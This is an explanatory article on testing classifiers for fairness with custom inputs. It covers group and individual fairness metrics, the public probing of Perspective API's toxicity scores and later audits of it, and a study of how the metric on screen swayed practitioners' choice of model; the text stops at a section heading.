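# Testing a model's fairness with your own inputs, and how the inputs and metrics shape the verdict

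## What it means to test a model for fairness with your own inputs

Fairness testing in machine learning means checking whether a model makes more mistakes, or produces worse outcomes, for some groups of people than for others. Developers usually run these checks on a fixed test set with a fixed list of groups. Some tools instead let users type a sentence, define a group or change a detail in somebody's record, and see what the model does. The sentence, group definition or altered record is a custom input, and an input together with the output the user observes is a probe.

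The simplest models to probe are classifiers. A classifier takes a case, such as a comment, a loan application or a photograph, and assigns it a label from a short list. Usually it computes a score first and compares it with a threshold. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) write the rule as Ŷ = 1 if R > t, where R is the score, t is the threshold and Ŷ is the model's label. For example, a toxicity classifier, which a website might use to find abusive comments, could give a comment a score of 0.7 and flag it because the threshold is 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments.

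### Groups, templates and altered cases

Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, built a tool for comparing toxicity classifiers and gave it to 24 practitioners, people who build, evaluate or deploy models. A user can define a group of records by typing a list of words, for example "african, african american, black", and the tool collects every comment in an existing dataset that contains one of them. Human raters have already marked those comments toxic or harmless, so the tool can report how often a model agreed with the raters. The user chooses only which of the existing comments to include, and the words do this imprecisely, since "black" also matches comments about black coffee.

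The same tool accepts templates, which are sentences with a blank. It fills the blank with identity terms, words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf" that name a social group. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) put several terms into "Some people are ___" and scored the results with an ordinary toxicity model. The sentence scored 0.98 with "gay", 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.04 with "Christian" and 0.02 with "straight". A template gives the user outputs for a few invented sentences that nobody has labelled, so the user has to supply the right answers.

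Altering a single case works in a similar way but starts from a real record. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool developed at Google that lets a user pick one person from a dataset, edit a field and run the model again. In the paper's demonstration, a neural network predicts from census data whether somebody earns at least $50,000 a year. Raising one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 moved the score from 0.336 to 0.991. This edit correctly showed the effect of that change for that person, but not that higher gains always raise the score. The most similar person whom the model put in the high-income class had no capital gains. When Wexler and colleagues plotted the score across the whole range of values, they found that the network associated both zero gains and large gains with high income, and small gains with low income.

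### A worked example

Suppose a site has 1,000 comments with known labels, 100 of them toxic. Its classifier flags 80 of the toxic comments and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A user then defines a group by typing in its name, and 120 of the comments match.

| | All 1,000 comments | 120 that name the group | The other 880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 80 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 62 of 80 |
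| Harmless comments flagged | 90 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 73% | 91% |
| Toxic accuracy | 80% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Non-toxic accuracy | 90% | 70% | 92.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Share of comments flagged | 17% | 40% | 14% |

Accuracy is the share of all comments that the model labels correctly. It is a poor guide when one label is rare. A program that flagged nothing would score 90% here and beat the model. Ashktorab and colleagues therefore split accuracy into toxic accuracy, the share of toxic comments that the model flags, and non-toxic accuracy, the share of harmless comments that it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. The program that flags nothing gets 0% toxic accuracy and 100% non-toxic accuracy, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

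The model's balanced accuracy is slightly lower for the group than for the whole dataset, 80% against 85%. This 5-point gap is the average of two larger gaps in opposite directions. When a comment names the group, the model catches 10 points more of the abuse but also flags 20 points more of the harmless comments, a pattern called over-flagging. If the model had caught all 20 toxic comments about the group, its balanced accuracy there would have been 85%, the same as on the other 880 comments, even though it would still have flagged 30 in 100 harmless comments. Real classifiers also show this pattern. For one minority group, a model that Ashktorab and colleagues trained had a toxic accuracy of 94.2% and a non-toxic accuracy of 59.5%.

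### Group fairness

Group fairness is the requirement that a model perform, or hand out outcomes, similarly across groups. Its definitions compare probabilities. Write A for group membership (1 for comments that name the group, 0 for the rest) and Y for the true label (1 for toxic). Demographic parity requires the model to flag both sets at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The invented model fails demographic parity by a wide margin, 14% against 40%. But a perfect model would also fail, because 17% of the comments that name the group really are toxic and only 9% of the others are. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because an unfair model can satisfy it. A lender could satisfy it by accepting the qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched.

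They propose equalized odds instead, which compares only cases with the same true label:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For a toxicity classifier, equalized odds requires equal toxic accuracy and equal non-toxic accuracy across groups. A perfect model always passes. The invented model fails both requirements. Its accuracy on toxic comments is 77.5% when they don't name the group and 90% when they do, and on harmless comments it is 92.5% and 70%. A harmless comment is therefore four times as likely to be flagged if it names the group (30% against 7.5%). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equality only among the cases that deserve the good outcome. In comment moderation the good outcome is staying up, so equal opportunity requires only equal non-toxic accuracy.

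### Individual fairness, and who counts as similar

A rate can look fine while two nearly identical people get opposite answers. Individual fairness addresses that case by requiring similar cases to receive similar outputs. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, state it as an inequality:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and Mx and My are the outcomes the classifier M gives them, usually expressed as probabilities. D measures how far apart the outcomes are, and d measures how far apart the people are for the task at hand. For example, two applicants with nearly the same creditworthiness must have nearly the same chance of getting a loan.

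For text, Garg and colleagues use a narrower condition, counterfactual token fairness, which requires that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε. Here f is the model's score, x′ is the sentence x with one identity term swapped for another, and ε is the largest gap the tester will accept. Ashktorab and colleagues use a simpler, related metric called prediction consistency, which is the share of comments whose classification stays the same when the identity term changes.

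All of this depends on the distance d, which no dataset contains. Dwork and colleagues call access to it one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect it to be public, open to revision, and either imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organization. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes learning the distance from data, "without further context", as "an ill-posed mathematical question". Software can still supply a default. The What-If Tool adds up the differences between two records over every input column, dividing each numeric difference by that column's spread. This is convenient, but it uses arithmetic to settle whether a difference in age should count like a difference in working hours.

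Swapping one word in a sentence is often a fair test, because the two versions are otherwise identical, but the swap can also change whether the sentence is toxic. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", which a good model should score differently because only the first is a common insult. They also trained a model to give almost equal scores whatever the identity term, and it missed 83 comments that the ordinary model had classified correctly. One author labelled these comments and judged that the identity term was part of what made 27 of them toxic.

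People can disagree even about which individuals are similar enough to be treated alike. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) took 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with very similar criminal histories. A model had rated one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. They asked 234 people whether the different ratings were fair. Each pair was similar by the researchers' measure, so the expected answer was "unfair". When respondents saw only the criminal histories, they answered "fair" 54% of the time, perhaps because one extra conviction seemed reason enough. Also showing race, sex or age made no statistically significant difference to the votes, but respondents treated these features differently in their written reasons. Of the 66 comments that mentioned age, 62% used it to defend the different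 ratings, while none of the 13 that mentioned race did. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure should include age and sex and leave out race, but the votes alone give little support for this.

People who agree on who is similar still have to decide how large a difference in treatment to accept. In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), annotators first judge whether two defendants are similarly situated, using cards that omit race, and then judge whether the gap between their risk scores is acceptable.

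### Matched pairs

Economists who study discrimination have long avoided much of this difficulty by making the cases themselves. If two applications differ in only one respect, the tester has to defend the view that this difference should not matter, rather than a general measure of similarity. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. Because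 the names were assigned at random, only the names could explain a gap of that size.

Testing a model with one pair of sentences is like judging the same data by a single employer. About 88% of the advertisements produced equal treatment, mostly because the employer called nobody. Another 8.4% favoured White applicants and 3.5% favoured African-American ones. Comparing two names is no more reliable. Emily got callbacks 7.9% of the time and Ebony 9.6%, so a study of only those names would have found the opposite of the overall result. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that chance alone could produce such variation between names.

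The researchers also had to check that people associated the names with the intended race. In a street survey in Chicago, people often failed to recognise Maurice and Jerome as African-American names, so the researchers dropped both. A name might also suggest social class, so they compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who had chosen that name, and found no sign that class explained the gap. People who fill a template with identity terms face the same problem, usually without survey data.

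A tester can give a model the same résumé twice under different names, whereas an employer would notice the duplicate. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 large language models, asking each for a yes or no on both résumés in 24,024 matched pairs. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Its two answers differed in only 5.8% of the pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. A single pair would therefore most likely have shown no difference, and almost a third of the pairs that did show one favoured the Black name, contrary to the overall gap. The newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

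The result also depends on how the model is asked to judge the inputs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons held up after correction for multiple testing, and switching between rating applicants and ranking them had effects comparable to those of changing the names.

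### Three claims a user may reach

After testing a few inputs, a user may say "this output is wrong", "the model treats this group worse" or "the model is unfair". People easily move from one claim to the next, but each later claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

One input and a judgement about the right answer are enough to show that an output is wrong. A toxicity score of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" shows an error, but it does not show unequal treatment. Garg and colleagues trained another model on text in which a single placeholder replaced all the identity terms, and it gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, this model flags both sentences, so it treats them equally but gets both wrong.

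"The model treats this group worse" is a comparison, so it needs enough cases to rule out luck and a decision about what counts as worse treatment. In the worked example, people who write harmless comments about the group are worse off than other writers, but people who want abuse of the group removed are better off. Template tests and group rates can also give different results. The placeholder model had no gap when Garg and colleagues swapped the terms it had trained on. On real comments, its average difference in toxic accuracy between identity terms rose from 8.2 to 11.4 points, while the difference in non-toxic accuracy fell from 8.4 to 3.9. A user who ran only the template test would have called the model an improvement, but with the group rates they would have had to decide which of the two differences to care about.

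Calling a model unfair means judging it against a standard. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) break this standard into three choices: which features to protect, which metric to apply and how large a gap to tolerate. Researchers have proposed 109 fairness metrics, and testers commonly either require one group's rate of good outcomes to reach 80% of the other's or allow a difference of up to 10%. Collecting more data does not settle these choices. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical statistics on outputs, true labels and group membership even though people might judge their fairness differently. In the worked example, changing only the metric changes the verdict. With a tolerance of 10 points, the model passes on balanced accuracy, where the gap is 5, and fails on non-toxic accuracy, where it is 20. Choosing between these verdicts means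 deciding how many harmless comments a site may remove to catch more abuse.

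## Sentences the public typed into Perspective API

In February 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, released a toxicity classifier called Perspective. Nieman Lab (2017) reported that Jigsaw was testing it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment likely to make you leave a discussion. Websites sent their comments to Perspective through an API, a connection that lets one program query another, and received a score between 0 and 1 for each. Jigsaw also put a text box on the project's website where anyone could type a sentence and see its score as a percentage. This let people with no access to the model or its training data test it in seconds.

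Many early testers looked for abuse that Perspective missed. MIT Technology Review found that "Trump sucks" scored 96% and "The Holocaust never happened" scored 21%. A Motherboard article archived in the AI Incident Database reported 4% for "women are not as smart as men". In these examples, rude words raised the score, and hateful claims in polite language scored low.

### "I am a man" and "I am a gay black woman"

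The best-known tests began after Wired published a map in the summer of 2017, based on 92 million comments scored with Perspective, that showed Vermont had the most toxic commenters in the United States. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, wanted to know what made a commenter toxic. She typed short descriptions of people into the demo and posted the scores in a Twitter thread, which the MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* describes. "I am a man" scored 20%, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 13*, and "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, according to Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017). Of the sentences West tried that mentioned a disability, "I am a woman who is deaf" scored highest.

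Violet Blue, who wrote the Engadget article, added sentences of her own. "I am a black sex worker" scored 89%, "I am a black trans woman with HIV" 77% and "People will die if they kill Obamacare" 95%. She suggested that Wired's map might only show where black people were discussing race, LGBTQ identity and health care. This was a guess, because the score of a typed sentence doesn't show how many Vermonters wrote such sentences, and Blue didn't examine any of their comments in the article.

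Other people typed pairs of sentences that were more alike. The scores in this table come from West's thread, Quartz, and *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a ConceptNet blog post by a language-technology developer.

| Sentence | Score | Altered sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am a man | 20% | I am a gay black woman | 87% |
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% | Hello, my name is Shaniqua | 21% |
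| Let's go get Italian food | 9% | Let's go get Mexican food | 29% |
| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% | Islam is a major world religion | 66% |
| racism is good | 35% | racism is bad | 60% |

The famous first pair is the least useful for finding the cause of a gap, because it changes sexuality, race and gender together. Any of the three words could account for most of the 67-point difference. Each ConceptNet pair changes only one word, so that word must account for the gap.

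### How the press read the scores

Engadget called West's results "shockingly discriminatory" and warned that they would lead to the censorship of entire populations. Roberts (2017) wrote in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, published in Fortune, that a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman" meant the tool would probably bury any comment containing the phrase. West's test showed only that this score was badly wrong, since the sentence is not rude to anybody.

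Jigsaw supplied the score, but each website chose its own threshold and decided what to do with comments above it. Cj Adams, Perspective's product manager, said in *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities*, a Community Signal podcast interview, that sites which ask commenters to reconsider their wording usually do so only above about 0.9. West's sentence scored just below 0.9, so it would have passed at that threshold but been caught at 0.8.

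Even a site that acts on the score may not disadvantage the person who wrote the comment. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw made this point about the same fault in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They imagine a model that gives high scores to every comment containing "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people can no longer easily discuss gay topics there. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments about gay topics appear sooner than others. If the site publishes each batch together after review, the bias may make no difference to any writer. Dixon and colleagues therefore call the fault in the model "unintended bias" and reserve "unfair" for the effects of using the model.

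Different sentences could also lead testers to opposite verdicts. The AI Incident Database's reports on this case include one from Infowars alleging bias against conservatives, one from Tablet about "a problem with Jews", and one from Engadget predicting that the far right would love the system. Someone who typed only "Trump sucks" might have concluded that Perspective protected Trump. A tester who picks sentences one at a time, with no rule for choosing them, can find support for almost any of these claims.

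### How Jigsaw explained and answered the results

Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was "still a work in progress" and that it expected false positives, meaning harmless comments with high scores. It told Fortune that the tool was an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time". Jigsaw didn't explain the pattern in either statement, but an unnamed person familiar with the company said in Roberts's article that phrases like West's tended to occur in comments that also contained swearing or other offensive language.

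Adams later conceded that the text box had led to "some misunderstanding" of Perspective. People took the demo for the product and read the percentage as a measure of how offensive a sentence was. The score estimates how likely a sentence is to resemble comments that people have called toxic. This correction is fair, but it doesn't justify the 87%, because a harmless self-description should not resemble abuse either.

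By April 2018 Jigsaw had also changed the demo. According to an update to the ConceptNet post, the new display lowered all the scores and labelled anything below a certain threshold "not toxic", while the model stayed fundamentally the same. Someone who retyped a sentence after such a change and got a better result could not tell whether Jigsaw had fixed the model or only changed the display.

The same update corrects the blogger's own mistake. The original post had said that Perspective used word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers learned from large collections of text. The Perspective team said that it didn't, and that names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because the model's vocabulary did not include them but did include typical white American names. The blogger had measured a real gap but could only guess at its cause from the scores. If the team is right, the cause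 is different from the one the blogger proposed, but names such as "DeShawn" still score higher.

### Why a harmless word raised the score

Google's teaching material for developers, *Pinpointing the Bias*, says that users found the problem after Jigsaw's own checks had missed it. Jigsaw had measured the model on a test set, where it did well, and had audited the human raters' labels, which were correct. The problem came from an imbalance in the comments the dataset contained, and a test set drawn from the same source would have the same imbalance.

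Dixon and colleagues show how this works with a classifier they trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share of the training comments was toxic, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005), six times the overall rate.

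Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Treating "gay" as a sign of abuse reduced those errors, because the guess was right more often than not. The shortcut produced errors on harmless comments containing the word, but the dataset had too few of these for the model to learn that the word itself is neutral. The problem was worse for short sentences like "I am a gay man", because toxic comments tended to be short and such sentences have no other words that could lower the score much.

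The same arithmetic gives about 19% for "Muslim", 12% for "white" and 11% for "black", so this explanation is much stronger for some words than for others. According to Google's teaching material, most training comments with terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. In the published Wikipedia figures, that is true of "gay" but not of "black" or "Muslim". Perspective may have been trained on more skewed data. Rieder and Skop interviewed people involved in the project and studied its documentation for *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021). They found that Jigsaw had never made fully clear what the main training set contained.

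### The remedy and the 50 terms

Dixon and colleagues repaired their classifier by adding harmless examples. They took 4,620 passages containing the over-represented terms from Wikipedia articles, adding enough for each term, at each comment length, to bring its share of toxic examples down to the overall level. They assumed that encyclopaedia text is not toxic, and when they had 1,000 passages labelled as a check, 99.5% were harmless. To separate the effect of balancing from that of extra data, they trained another version with 4,620 passages chosen at random. They trained each version ten times.

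To measure the result, the researchers put identity terms into harmless templates ("I am ___") and toxic ones ("I hate all ___"), which gave 77,000 labelled sentences. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. This total fell by 29% in the balanced version and rose by 5% in the random one. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The balanced version still treated the terms unequally, but the experiment is good evidence that the imbalance contributed to the bias, since correcting it reduced the bias and adding the same amount of random text did not.

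The authors drew up the list of terms by hand. Their text mentions 51, and their charts show these 50:

| Category | Terms |
|---|---|
| Sexuality and gender | lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, trans, queer, lgbt, lgbtq, homosexual, straight, heterosexual, male, female, nonbinary |
| Race, ethnicity and nationality | african, african american, black, white, european, hispanic, latino, latina, latinx, mexican, canadian, american, asian, indian, middle eastern, chinese, japanese |
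| Religion | christian, muslim, jewish, buddhist, catholic, protestant, sikh, taoist |
| Age | old, older, young, younger, teenage, millennial, middle aged, elderly |
| Disability | blind, deaf, paralyzed |

A model could score the 50 words on the list equally and still overrate the toxicity of sentences about people the list leaves out. Rieder and Skop point out that it contains no terms for social class. It also lacks "sex worker" and "HIV", both of which Blue had typed, and even "woman".

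### Are bare sentences a fair test?

One objection to West's test, and to templates, is that hardly anyone posts "I am a gay black woman" as a complete comment. Real comments are longer, reply to someone and have a topic, so a model might misjudge a six-word sentence but still handle real discussion well.

The usual reply is that the sentences are bare on purpose. In a real comment, dozens of words affect the score, so nobody can tell from the total what "gay" contributed. Swapping one word in a bare sentence isolates that word's effect. This is a good defence of the Christianity and Islam pair, but not of West's.

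A word's effect on the score of a bare sentence may differ from its effect in real comments, as Jigsaw's own results suggest. Vasserman's *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides from the Perspective team, compares the first version of the toxicity model with the sixth. The newer model showed "real improvement" on template sentences but mixed results on real comments. The bias was worse on short comments than on comments in general, and the fix narrowed that difference without removing the bias. The objection is therefore partly right, because short test sentences overstate the problem for a typical comment. But real comments can be short too, and the slides include examples that anyone might post, such as "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which a naively trained model scored at 0.82.

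To address the gap between templates and real text, Jigsaw built a test set from real comments, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. According to Vasserman's slides, the set has about 2 million comments, of which roughly 360,000 are labeled for the identities they mention. Vasserman also credits the public demo with helping the team find and fix problems, so the sentences people typed there were useful to Jigsaw despite their weaknesses as evidence.

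Some biases involve no identity term, so swapping "gay" for "straight" in a template would not expose them. The MIT Center for Civic Media essay describes how posts by women of colour vanished from the writer's feed when she asked a filter based on Perspective for less rude posts. Some of the missing posts were friendly messages in African American English. She then typed another friendly phrase in that dialect into the demo and got a high toxicity score. The phrase was only one example, but she tried it because of what she had seen happen to real posts. Fortune (2019) later reported that researchers who ran collections of tweets through Perspective had found the same pattern.

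### AlgorithmWatch's 198 phrases

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, tested phrases more systematically. For *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, it scored 198 phrases in English, French and German, varying the adjectives that described the writer. The phrases also read more like comments than West's. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "French man" scored 3%. Phrases with "as a Black person" or "as a gay" consistently scored higher than equivalent phrases with other adjectives.

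Scores varied even more between languages than between adjectives. A comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. AlgorithmWatch says this is probably due to different training data, but Google did not answer its detailed questions. Part of the German result may be unrelated to the word for "gay". Other researchers have since found that Perspective generally rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026). But AlgorithmWatch also found the largest differences between adjectives in German, which a general upward shift would not by itself explain.

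With 198 phrases, AlgorithmWatch could support the claim, as West could not, that Perspective systematically gave higher scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain groups. The conclusion no longer depends on one odd result, and a reader can see which adjectives have similar effects on the score. The review provides less evidence about what happened to people's comments. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would have published both the 32% sentence and the 3% sentence. The German sentence, at 71%, would have exceeded that threshold but not one of 0.9. AlgorithmWatch's staff also chose every phrase, so groups and ways of writing that did not occur to them went untested.

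### IndieLabel: audits by people without technical training

A team led by Michelle Lam at Stanford tried to remove that last limit by letting ordinary users decide what to investigate, while sparing them the work of collecting evidence. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, present a web tool called IndieLabel and test it on Perspective. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes a session, which takes about half an hour:

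1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The selection covers the whole range of toxicity, with extra examples near the threshold, where opinions matter most.
2. In about 30 seconds the tool trains a personal model that predicts how this user would rate thousands of other comments. It does this by collaborative filtering, the technique that shopping sites use to guess a customer's taste from the choices of similar customers. Here the similar customers are the raters whose individual labels the dataset has kept.
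3. The user picks a topic from a menu or defines one by typing a string of related words.
4. A chart shows the comments on that topic and marks where Perspective's verdict differs from the user's predicted one.
5. The user reads the disputed comments, selects the convincing ones and writes a note on why each is or is not toxic.
6. The tool assembles these into a report for the developer.

The design reverses the usual comparison by measuring Perspective against the user's opinion. This gives the user a set of right answers for thousands of comments, which West never had. It also introduces a new source of error, because the user gave only about 20 of those answers. A disagreement on the chart may mean either that Perspective is wrong in the user's opinion or that the personal model wrongly predicted that opinion. The user can tell which by reading the individual comments before reporting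 them.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the method. They independently found problems that expert audits had already documented, which is some evidence that it works. They also raised issues that Lam and colleagues call "previously underreported". Perspective let through veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma, and it flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Participants also found that it over-flagged discussion of sensitive subjects like race and sexual assault.

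These topics were "underreported", but Stanford HAI goes too far in saying that expert auditors were unaware of them. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that had measured the problem with reclaimed slurs, and VentureBeat reported that Perspective correctly handled only 54% of them in one test. The journalists who typed "women are not as smart as men" in 2017 had also found an example of veiled hate, though not a pattern. The 17 participants added examples from their own experience, backed by sets of real comments that a developer could inspect.

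They also disagreed with one another. On a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, some objected only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. An IndieLabel report gives evidence from many real comments that Perspective departs from one person's standard on a given topic. When several people with different standards report the same departure, the case for changing the model is much stronger.

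IndieLabel users can search only real comments already in its dataset, so they cannot change one word and see how the score changes, as West could in seconds with the demo. West could show that a particular sentence got an absurd score, but not how often such sentences occur or how they score on average. The two methods work best in sequence, with users first typing sentences to form a hunch and then checking it against real comments. *Anyone Can Audit!*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, introduces a later public version of IndieLabel that lets users send their reports to an open database of AI flaws, so a finding no longer depends on a journalist noticing a tweet.

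### The end of the service

Perspective is still running in early December 2026. Jigsaw will keep it active until 31 December, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February.

The 2017 tests had become impossible to repeat well before that. Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without publishing a full record of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A sentence that scores 30% today may have scored 87% in 2017, and outsiders cannot use the old model to find out why.

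Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, researchers will be able to look up these scores and compare texts grouped by the words they contain, but not change a word in a text and score it again.

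## How the metric on screen changed which model practitioners chose

Perspective's demo showed people one score per sentence from a single model, but developers often have to choose between several models using a screen of statistics about each. In the summer of 2022, Ashktorab and colleagues asked their 24 practitioners to choose between the same three toxicity classifiers four times, with different evidence on screen each time. Most participants changed their choice at least once.

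### The participants and the question

The researchers recruited 24 participants at four US institutions by email, word of mouth and through earlier participants. All had some work experience or education in AI, and seven had a great deal. They knew less about fairness, and ten had only followed it in the news or heard about it from friends and family.

Each participant imagined designing a new social media platform where people post announcements for colleagues and friends. Toxic comments had been a problem, so colleagues had built three classifiers to flag them, and the participant had to decide which one to deploy. This is a broader question than which model is fairest, since someone could knowingly deploy a less fair model because it catches more abuse.

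### Three models, two of them nearly identical

All three models started from BERT, a language model developed at Google. The researchers trained it further on a public dataset of 1.8 million comments, 8% of which human raters had judged toxic.

- Model A is the standard model. Each batch of its training examples contained as many toxic comments as harmless ones, so it could not do well by ignoring the rarer kind.
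- For Model B, the researchers aimed at individual fairness. They used an algorithm called SenSeI, which trains a model to treat sentences alike if they differ only in an identity term, such as "My friend is American" and "My friend is gay". It covered the 50 terms on the list that Dixon and colleagues had drawn up at Jigsaw.
- For Model C, they aimed at group fairness. They formed six groups of comments according to the identity terms in them, with one group for religions, for example. They then trained the model to reach a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on the training comments in every group.

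The finished models performed as follows.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Prediction consistency | Average gap for minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (standard) | 89.61% | 49.70% | 6.04 points |
| B (individual fairness) | 88.29% | 73.62% | 4.51 points |
| C (group fairness) | 88.30% | 72.25% | 4.60 points |

The last column shows the average absolute difference between a model's balanced accuracy on each minority group and its balanced accuracy on all comments. Training for either kind of fairness lowered balanced accuracy by about 1.3 points and improved both fairness measures. Consistency improved substantially. Changing the identity term changed Model A's verdict on about half of the comments, compared with just over a quarter for the other two models.

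B and C are almost the same on all three measures, with B very slightly ahead on both fairness measures. Anyone choosing from this table would have a real decision to make between A and the other two, but almost no reason to choose between B and C. The participants saw results for a few groups and a few sentences, not the two fairness columns. On that evidence they preferred C to B by 12 to 2, and then B to C by 16 to 1.

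### Four views and four choices

Every participant went through the same four tasks in the same order:

1. They saw each model's accuracy, toxic accuracy, non-toxic accuracy and balanced accuracy on all the comments, along with counts of its correct and incorrect labels. The instructions warned that accuracy alone could mislead.
2. They saw the same four metrics for three groups of comments. One group contained the words "african", "african american" or "black", another contained words for sexual minorities, and the last contained "blind", "deaf" or "paralyzed".
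3. They saw four sentences, each with three identity terms swapped in, such as "a sad day for [lesbian, white, american] people everywhere". For each version, the screen showed only whether each model called it toxic.
4. They ran ten tests of their own on groups or sentences, using either the researchers' examples or inputs they had made up.

After each task they named the model they would deploy.

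| After seeing | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall metrics | 21 (88%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |
| Group metrics | 10 (42%) | 2 (8%) | 12 (50%) |
| Sentences with swapped terms | 7 (29%) | 16 (67%) | 1 (4%) |
| Results of ten tests | 9 (38%) | 11 (46%) | 4 (17%) |

Ashktorab and colleagues point out that in each of the first three tasks, the most popular model was the one they had trained for the kind of metric on screen. The match is weakest in the group task, where only two more people chose C than A.

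Model B gained 14 supporters between the second and third tasks, so at least 14 of the 24 participants changed their choice. At most two moved away from B, because only two had chosen it before. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 700 times. B's final lead over A, 11 to 9, is much less certain. With so few participants, the share of similar practitioners who would choose B could be anywhere from about 28% to 65%.

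### Missed abuse against over-flagging

The participants' written reasons show that many were deciding which kind of mistake was worse. Model A caught more toxic comments than the other two models but also flagged more harmless ones. After the first task, 17 of the 21 people who chose A cited its toxic accuracy, and the other four cited its balanced accuracy. "We would rather overpredict toxicity than underpredict," one wrote. The three who chose B or C wanted to protect harmless comments. One of them recalled platforms that had angered users by taking down harmless posts.

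The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the site does with flagged comments, as Dixon and colleagues had argued about Perspective, and the scenario did not specify this. Some participants wrote as if flagged comments would disappear, although the instructions said only that the classifiers would "catch and flag" them. Ashktorab and colleagues later raise this question, and in the closing feedback participants said they were unsure how to weigh the two kinds of error. Supporters of A and C may therefore have disagreed partly because they made different guesses about what the platform would do with flagged comments.

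The disagreement continued in the group task, but now both sides could say they were protecting minorities. All ten people who chose A wanted to catch abuse in comments that mentioned minority groups. Of the 12 who chose C, seven cited non-toxic accuracy and five cited balanced accuracy. One of them wrote that A was "clearly flagging many normal comments that mention a minority group as toxic".

Ashktorab and colleagues take the ten votes for A as a sign that group accuracy figures don't reveal unfairness well enough. They recommend also showing how far a model departs from equalized odds, which requires toxic and non-toxic accuracy to both be equal across groups. This would help people who had overlooked A's treatment of harmless comments, but it wouldn't change the minds of those who had noticed it and still thought missed abuse was worse. The reasons participants gave don't show how many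 of the ten had overlooked it.

### Green triangles and bold numbers

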